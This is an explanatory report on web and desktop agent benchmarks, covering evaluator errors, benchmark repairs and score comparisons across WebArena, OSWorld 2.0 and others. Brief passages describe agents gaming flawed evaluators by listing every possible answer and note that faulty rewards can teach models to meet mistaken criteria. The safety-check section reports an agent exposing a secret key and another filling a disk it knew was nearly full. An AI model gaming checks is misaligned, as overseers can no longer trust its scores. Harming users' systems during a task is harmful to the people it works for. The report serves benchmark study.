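WebArena runs its own copies of websites, so it avoids most of OSWorld's trouble with live pages. Its main problem is checking whether an agent's result is correct.

*WebChoreArena* (2025) examined 684 WebArena tasks, leaving out those that use the map site. Three agents, running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all failed the same 229 tasks. The researchers judged 134 of these tasks faulty, 75 because of errors in the task or its reference answer and 59 because of problems with evaluation. The 134 tasks are about 20% of the 684, so if they can't be passed, the highest possible score on that set is about 80%. The count doesn't include any faulty tasks that at least one agent passed.

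Evaluators also mark correct attempts as failures when the task itself has no errors. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed every failed attempt by GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks selected from WebArena. They tested the model with 15 and 25 steps, with and without written guidance on how to do the tasks. They changed a failure to a success only if the records, and not just the agent's own claim, showed that it had met the request.

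| Setting | Successes according to the evaluator | After human review | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 29.7% | 35.2% | +5.5 |
| 15 steps with guidance | 29.7% | 37.0% | +7.3 |
| 25 steps | 26.1% | 34.5% | +8.5 |
| 25 steps with guidance | 30.9% | 38.2% | +7.3 |

The evaluator's mistakes affected comparisons as well as individual scores. When the unguided agent was given ten more steps, its score fell by 3.6 points in the original grading but by only 0.6 points, or one task, after review. Gan and colleagues did not give the same review to runs the evaluator had marked as successes, so their corrections could only raise scores.

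WebArena's evaluators also count some failures as successes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that flawed text matching made the benchmark overestimate agents' performance by 5.2%. If an evaluator only checks whether the answer contains a certain phrase, an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. The same evaluator can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) finds that rule-based evaluators tend to underreport success overall, which agrees with Gan and colleagues.

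*WebArena Verified* describes an audit of all 812 tasks, in which its developers clarified ambiguous instructions and fixed faulty evaluators. Agents must now answer in a fixed format, and the new evaluators treat "Jan" and "January" as the same month instead of comparing the text letter by letter. When a task requires a change to a site, the evaluator checks that the site's stored data changed.

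ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation gives an example of a false pass that the new version catches. An agent is asked to retrieve some data but only opens the page that contains it. The original evaluator checked whether the agent had reached the right page and accepted the attempt. The new evaluator also requires the agent to state what kind of task it carried out, and rejects the attempt.

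*WebArena Verified* reports that its repairs reduced false negatives, which are successes that the evaluator rejects, by about 11% for the one agent it reports on. If that is a relative reduction, the effect on scores is small, because an agent losing 8 points to false negatives would regain less than one. An 11-point rise in the score would be much larger, comparable to the gain from a new generation of models. The leading WebArena results, including cotomi Act's 75.7%, are for the original tasks, so they don't show how today's best agents would do on the repaired ones.

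The human score on WebArena, 78.24%, also comes from the original tasks. Half of the students' failures came from misreading the request or leaving work unfinished, so faulty tasks could account for at most about 11 points. The students would probably have scored between 78% and 89% on a repaired test. If they had scored near 89%, cotomi Act would still be well behind them.

Even self-hosted websites can become hard to reproduce. *Web$hell* (2026) tested agents on only 789 of the 812 repaired tasks, because the researchers could not download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 need.

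### Edited WebVoyager lists

Magnitude's developers dropped 53 outdated tasks from WebVoyager's 643, which left the list of 590 on which Surfer 2 later scored 97.1%.

Shortening the list added at most 8 points to Surfer 2's score. The agent passed about 573 of the 590 remaining tasks. On the full list, it would have scored 89.1% if it had failed all 53 dropped tasks and 97.4% if it had passed them all. If the dropped tasks really were impossible, leaving them out gives a better estimate of the agent's ability, but the result isn't directly comparable with scores on the full list. WebVoyager's own agent scored 59.1% on all 643 tasks in 2024, when far fewer of them would have been out of date.

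*Emergence WebVoyager* rewrote the WebVoyager benchmark as 535 tasks with standard rules for filling in details such as dates, handling failures and judging the results. Pairs of human judges agreed 95.9% of the time. OpenAI's Operator scored 68.6% on this version, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on the original.

That drop is much larger than the increase from any list that only removes broken tasks. But the rewritten test changed both the tasks and the judging, and the websites had changed too, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Operator also scored 61.3% on Online-Mind2Web with human judges, which makes it more likely that the 87% was too high.

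### Repairing a benchmark or freezing it

XLANG Lab argues that OSWorld would have changed even if it had been left alone, because websites and developers' own copies of the tasks were already changing. Few developers had a reason to report errors, because they gained nothing from corrections. Repairing the benchmark centrally and rerunning the leading agents at least tested those agents on the same tasks again.

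Repairs also matter for training, because reinforcement learning with a faulty evaluator can teach a model to meet the evaluator's mistaken criteria. XLANG Lab says it underestimated how much human work it takes to create reliable rewards.

Epoch AI argues that continual changes to a benchmark make comparisons over time less meaningful. If repairs make tasks easier, scores rise even when models have not improved. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers freeze a benchmark's environment when they release it and avoid websites that change. Every agent then faces the same known errors, so old and new scores can still be compared.

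However, freezing a benchmark only works if its maintainers control the whole environment. They can't freeze a live website such as TripAdvisor, so a task that was possible in 2024 may be impossible now even if its files are identical. A stable version of OSWorld would have to either use copies of the websites, which XLANG Lab has begun to build for some tasks, or leave out the tenth of tasks that use live data.

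Maintainers can also repair tasks while keeping every old version available. WebArena-Verified gives each task a revision number and records the versions of the evaluators and task data with every result. This is useful because the same test name can refer to different sets of tasks. *WebArena Verified* describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, while ServiceNow's documentation describes one of 258.

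WebArena-Verified also saves the agent's answer and the traffic between its browser and the website. When the maintainers correct an evaluator, they can rescore old attempts without running the agents again. If they change an instruction, they need a new run, because the agent was following the old one. ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* makes new runs easier by providing website copies up to 92% smaller than the originals.

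XLANG Lab published a log of its July 2025 fixes to OSWorld and tells developers to compare new results only with others from the corrected version. The leaderboard lists each entry's date but not its task version, so readers can't easily tell which later corrections applied to a particular score.

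## Harder benchmarks built after agents reached the human figures

Repairing a benchmark makes it more accurate but leaves its tasks about as short as before. In June 2026, two months after single models passed the human figure on the verified leaderboard, XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0. It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks. The best agent in the first tests completed about a fifth of the new tasks.

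### One reimbursement claim

*OSWORLD 2.0* illustrates the benchmark with a task in which the agent must file an expense claim on ExpenseFlow, an old-fashioned reimbursement website that XLANG Lab hosts for the test. A guide to the site, open at the start, explains which account codes to use and which documents to upload.

The agent has to find everything else. Receipts and e-tickets are in the user's email, and the matching charges are in an online bank account. The form also requires employee details that appear only in a report the user filed earlier. An email that changes the claim can arrive while the agent is working, and the agent has to notice it and correct earlier entries. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, and only the user can explain why.

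For such cases, the benchmark includes a simulated user, a language model that answers questions from a fixed set of facts about the task. An agent that guesses instead of asking, or doesn't recheck the inbox, can file a claim that looks complete but is wrong.

Trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, drawing on tutorials, forum posts and their own work. XLANG Lab hosts copies of 31 websites so that these tasks don't break when a live site changes, as some of the original tasks did. The team also looked for loopholes. For example, if a task requires the shortest walking route but the evaluator checks only the stops, an agent could pass with a driving route.

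Each task has an average of 27.25 checkpoints, which the evaluator applies to the final state of the machine. Scripts do most of the checking, and language models account for 11.53% of the total score. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, while binary completion counts a task as complete only if every checkpoint passes. Epoch AI charts binary completion with a budget of 500 steps.

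The main results include human times but no human success rate. Two annotators completed each task during quality checks, and the team removed tasks that remained infeasible or ambiguous, so people can do the remaining tasks. But the team also revised tasks and checkpoints in response to disagreements, so these runs don't show how often an ordinary user would meet every requirement on the first attempt. That rate could be well below 100%, since the students in the original study failed more than a quarter of much shorter tasks.

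### The first results

XLANG Lab and its collaborators gave every model screenshots and up to 500 steps. For models with results in both action settings, the table shows the better one. The last column is the cost per attempt divided by the binary completion rate.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | about $350 |
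| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | about $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | about $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | about $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | about $52 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 | about $143 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 | about $136 |

Opus 4.8 completed about 22 of the 108 tasks, although it scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, according to the paper. Each of the top three binary scores has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.7 could easily be due to chance, and its lead over GPT-5.5 is also uncertain.

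Models with similar OSWorld scores performed very differently on the new tasks. MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.6 scored 75.2% and 73.1% on the corrected OSWorld tasks, both above the students, but each completed only five of the new tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had scored slightly lower than both on OSWorld, completed nine, and its partial score was nearly twice theirs.

Success rates also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that people finish in under 45 minutes. No model exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and no plotted model completed any task longer than 163 minutes.

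### Hidden facts, missed updates and skipped checks

The researchers labelled each task with the difficulties it contains, then read agents' attempts to see whether they reached those difficulties and failed because of them. Agents did worst when they had to work out unstated facts, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting records or adapt to changes.

In the purchase-order task, a team-chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading another request. A later correction changes the budget and the vendor rules. Agents often kept following the old rules. In a visa-related task that lacked some financial evidence, weaker agents submitted an incomplete application instead of asking the user for the missing evidence.

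Agents also skipped checks before submitting. One agent working on the reimbursement claim read the account-code rules and compared the receipts with the bank charges, but the claim could still have wrong fields or missing documents. In another task, agents built a plausible support bracket from an engineering drawing in the design program FreeCAD, but its geometry was wrong.

Every model spent less than 7% of its activity recovering from errors or repairing earlier work. These agents failed most of their tasks, so the low share probably means that they missed many errors or left them uncorrected, rather than that they made few.

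Messages that arrive mid-task and questions to the user are the most distinctive features of OSWorld 2.0, but they can't explain most of the failures. Only ten tasks change while the agent is working, and only six test whether it asks the user for help, so together they account for at most 16 of Opus 4.8's roughly 86 failures. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also had partial scores of 45% to 46% on the ten changing tasks, only slightly below their overall averages. Unstated facts and long lists of items matter more, since each affects 43 tasks.

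Separate safety checks found harm that the main score doesn't measure. One agent could publish a code repository as requested but expose a secret access key stored in it. Another detected that the machine had only 398 MB of free space, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk.

### Why partial and binary scores diverge

Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8%. If it passed each checkpoint with that probability, independently of the others, its chance of completing a task with the average number of checkpoints would be

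$$0.548^{27.25} \approx 0.00000008$$

or about one in 13 million. It would need to pass 94.4% of checkpoints to complete 20.6% of such tasks. Tasks with fewer checkpoints would be easier, but the difference is so large that the successes must cluster in particular tasks. An agent that understands a task and finds the right records can pass nearly all its checkpoints, while one wrong assumption at the start can make many of them fail together.

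Results on the original OSWorld show similar clustering by whole task. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. It earned full credit on 42 tasks in every run, on two tasks in four of the five runs, and on the other six in none. Those six may include faulty tasks as well as ones the model can't do.

The two OSWorld 2.0 scores also show how far agents got on tasks they didn't finish. If $P$ is the partial score and $B$ the binary completion rate, the average partial score on unfinished tasks is

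$$m = \frac{P - B}{1 - B}$$

This gives 43% for Opus 4.8 and 42% for GPT-5.5, so the two models got about equally far on the tasks they failed. The difference between their partial scores comes almost entirely from the tasks that Opus finished.

The more useful score depends on what happens after the agent stops. An accounts department may reject a reimbursement claim that meets only 25 of 27 requirements, so binary completion is more useful to someone who wants to delegate the whole job. Partial work may still help a user who plans to review a draft, though finding the two errors could take a long time.

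Binary completion also magnifies evaluator errors. If 1% of checkpoints wrongly rejected correct work, a perfect agent would have a partial score of 99% but would be credited with completing only about 76% of tasks with the average number of checkpoints. XLANG Lab checked for such errors before the release, but even a few would noticeably lower the completion rate.

### Scores since June 2026

Partial scores rose quickly. In September, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 17.8 points above the best in the original paper.

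Aggarwal and colleagues tested several newer models themselves, using the same virtual machines and timing for each. To save money, they used 52 OSWorld 2.0 tasks from a pool of 63, chosen to keep models' scores and rankings close to those on all 63. The table shows the best-scoring setting they tested for each model.

| Model | Partial score | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.9% | 21 minutes | $8.18 |
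| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.2% | 51 minutes | $5.02 |
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 52.1% | 23 minutes | $10.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning | 39.1% | 33 minutes | $8.86 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 34.0% | 25 minutes | $0.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.5% | 80 minutes | $5.63 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.1% | 28 minutes | Not listed |

The results support OpenAI's claim of a large improvement. Astra also cost about a ninth as much per task as Opus 4.8 had in June. Its average time of 21 minutes is far below the human median of 1.6 hours, although the tasks aren't all the same. The two Claude models might have scored higher with more reasoning.

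Scores from different testers can still differ widely. MiniMax M3 had a partial score of 22.3% in the original paper but no more than 4.1% here. The choice of tasks and the software that ran the model could each explain some of the difference.

Astra's partial score also does not determine how many tasks it finished. If its unfinished tasks averaged 43% credit, as those of Opus 4.8 did, Astra completed about 59% of the set. If they averaged 70%, it completed about 23%. Agents that make fewer mistakes will probably get further on the tasks they fail, so Astra's completion rate could be well below 59%.

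Binary results have improved too, but from a low base. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three agents. A manager chooses one subtask at a time, an executor does it with no memory of earlier rounds, and an auditor inspects the machine without changing anything. The manager records work as finished only after the auditor confirms it, so the next step doesn't build on an executor's false claim of success.

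With this framework, Qwen3.7-Plus completed nine of the 108 tasks (8.3%), compared with three in the original paper. The framework could assign subtasks to a command-line agent, while the original test gave the model only screenshots and mouse and keyboard control, so some of the gain may come from better tools.

Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 20.0% to 34.3% on a smaller set of tasks. Ma and colleagues say the set has 34 tasks, but the percentages match 7 and 12 successes out of 35. Either way, the gain is about five tasks. The result is encouraging but doesn't replace the 20.6% from June, because the smaller set covers only about a third of the benchmark.

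### Chains of old tasks

OSWorld 2.0 changed the tasks, their length and the scoring, whereas *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joined existing OSWorld tasks into 347 chains of two to four and kept the original evaluators. Software checked that each task would leave the machine in a state where the next could still run, and a language model rejected combinations that made no sense for one user.

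The best of four models completed 31% of the chains. The models had 75 steps per task, so the budget grew with the chain.

Longer chains are harder to complete even if each task is no harder than before. An agent with a 79% chance of completing each task, about what GPT-5.5 scored on OSWorld, would complete 62% of two-task chains, 49% of three-task chains and 39% of four-task chains. These rates average about 50%, so needing several successes in a row would explain around 29 of the 48 points between 79% and 31%.

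The other 19 points could come from the agent losing track of the work, but the chains also use only about half of the OSWorld tasks, and that half may be harder than average. Also, when the agent receives the whole chain in one prompt, the evaluators run only at the end, so a later task can spoil the result of an earlier one.

Giving the tasks one at a time helped three of the four models. With a single prompt, most failures were errors in the files and other results the agents produced. With separate prompts, agents more often made scattered progress or stopped engaging with later tasks. Setup and runtime problems caused only 3% of the failures examined, so the task chains themselves seem to work.

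### Many subgoals and unfamiliar desktops

OSWorld-Pro also has longer tasks, with an average of 9.2 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. Its 305 tasks use 3.45 applications on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld. In one group of 79 tasks, the agent works on less common versions of Linux or with unfamiliar desktop interfaces.

For their headline score, Zhilin Wang and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent completes every feasible subgoal. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 77.7%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 74.8%. Weaker models scored much further below their OSWorld results. MiniMax M3 scored 28.9% overall and 10.1% on the unfamiliar desktops. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 60.8% on those desktops and about 82% on the other two groups of tasks.

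GPT-5.6 Sol grades the attempts from screenshots, and its judgments of subgoal completion matched human labels 94.1% of the time. A subgoal counts as completed even if the agent later undoes the work. This is more lenient than OSWorld 2.0, which checks only the final state.

In the judge's records, Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each impossible subgoal, Sonnet 5 nearly 40 and MiniMax M3 about 81.

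### Six platforms in one test

OS-Omni, from November 2026, tests whether agents can work on more than one operating system. It has 48 tasks on each of six platforms and 12 more that combine a desktop with an Android phone. Eighteen purpose-built applications, including a bank, a shop and a travel site, appear in 180 of its 300 tasks.

The table gives the success rates for people and the three best models.

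| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Average of the seven | 77.3% | 68.5% | 66.1% | 58.6% |

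On average, Opus 5.5 scores 8.8 points below people. It leads Astra only because the average gives the 12 combined tasks as much weight as each set of 48 tasks. Astra completed more tasks in total, 201 to Opus's 200.

*OS-Omni* reports that people needed 67.54 steps and 201 seconds per task on average. Its tasks therefore have many more steps than OSWorld's but take less than twice as long, and they are much shorter than OSWorld 2.0's. The annotators also adjusted the tasks so that different platforms needed similar numbers of steps. Length is probably not the main reason the three models struggled elsewhere, since all three beat people by at least 10 points on Linux.

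Agents often left the wrong final state. One submitted the same bank transfer twice. Another made five confirmed travel bookings, but one was a duplicate and a required booking was missing. The test software may have made such mistakes more likely, because by default it showed models only the current screenshot and the three most recent steps. An agent could not see a booking it had made 20 steps earlier unless it returned to the page.

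### Other new benchmarks

Some newer benchmarks already leave little room for better agents to score higher. MyPCBench has 184 tasks built around one person's files and accounts. In Alibaba's comparison from August, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62.0% on it. Aggarwal and colleagues later measured 93.6% for GPT-6 Astra on 38 of the tasks, and 94.2% on 26 long tasks from CUA-World, the task collection behind Gym-Anything. Both of Astra's scores include partial credit and rely on language models as judges, so they don't show that it finished more than 90% of the tasks.

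Web benchmarks have also become harder. The best scores in the Odysseys (76.5%) and WebArena-Pro (62.3%) papers are below the 97.1% on WebVoyager but far above the first binary results on OSWorld 2.0.

Two more suites mix the graphical interface with other tools. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields, and WeaveBench, which has 114 tasks that combine clicking, commands, code and web browsing. Only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam list graphical software as the main tool, so a low score may have little to do with using a graphical interface. On WeaveBench, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 41.2% of the tasks in one agent program and 13.2% in another, so it is hard to tell how difficult the tasks are for the model itself.

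### Longer tasks, stricter scoring or new skills

Claude Opus 4.7 took four of the desktop tests, which helps separate the reasons for lower scores.

| Test | Work in each task | What counts as success | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | One short task | Script accepts the final state | 78.0% to 82.8% |
| OSWorld-Pro | 9.2 subgoals in order | Judge sees every feasible subgoal completed at some point | 76.7% |
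| ChainWorld | Two to four OSWorld tasks | Every original script accepts the result | 31% at most |
| OSWorld 2.0 | About 1.6 hours of human work | Every checkpoint passes at the end | 18.2% |

How tasks are checked seems to affect scores a great deal. An OSWorld-Pro task has more separate parts than a ChainWorld chain, yet Opus 4.7 scored at least 45 points higher on OSWorld-Pro. A judge working from screenshots may accept a subgoal that a script would reject because of a wrong cell or an unsaved file. The tasks and the model's settings also differ, so scoring can't explain the whole gap.

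Strict scoring accounts for about half of Opus 4.7's drop from OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0. With credit for every checkpoint passed, the model would score about 49% on OSWorld 2.0, roughly 30 points below its OSWorld result. Requiring complete success lowers the score by another 31 points.

ChainWorld and the failures on the longest OSWorld 2.0 tasks suggest that longer tasks are also harder for agents, but agents did badly even on the shorter new tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* rated a task easy for agents if five models averaged a partial score above 70%, and hard if they averaged below 30%. Of the tasks that people finish in under 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. For example, a person can easily close a moving pop-up, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the button used to be.

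The new tasks therefore require agents to find unstated facts, notice when information has changed and check the whole result before they stop, skills that the original OSWorld hardly tested. Agents can already handle many of the individual steps. Partial scores above 70% suggest that the newest models are much better at these tasks than those of June 2026. Binary scores for the same models on all 108 tasks would show how often they can complete a task in full.
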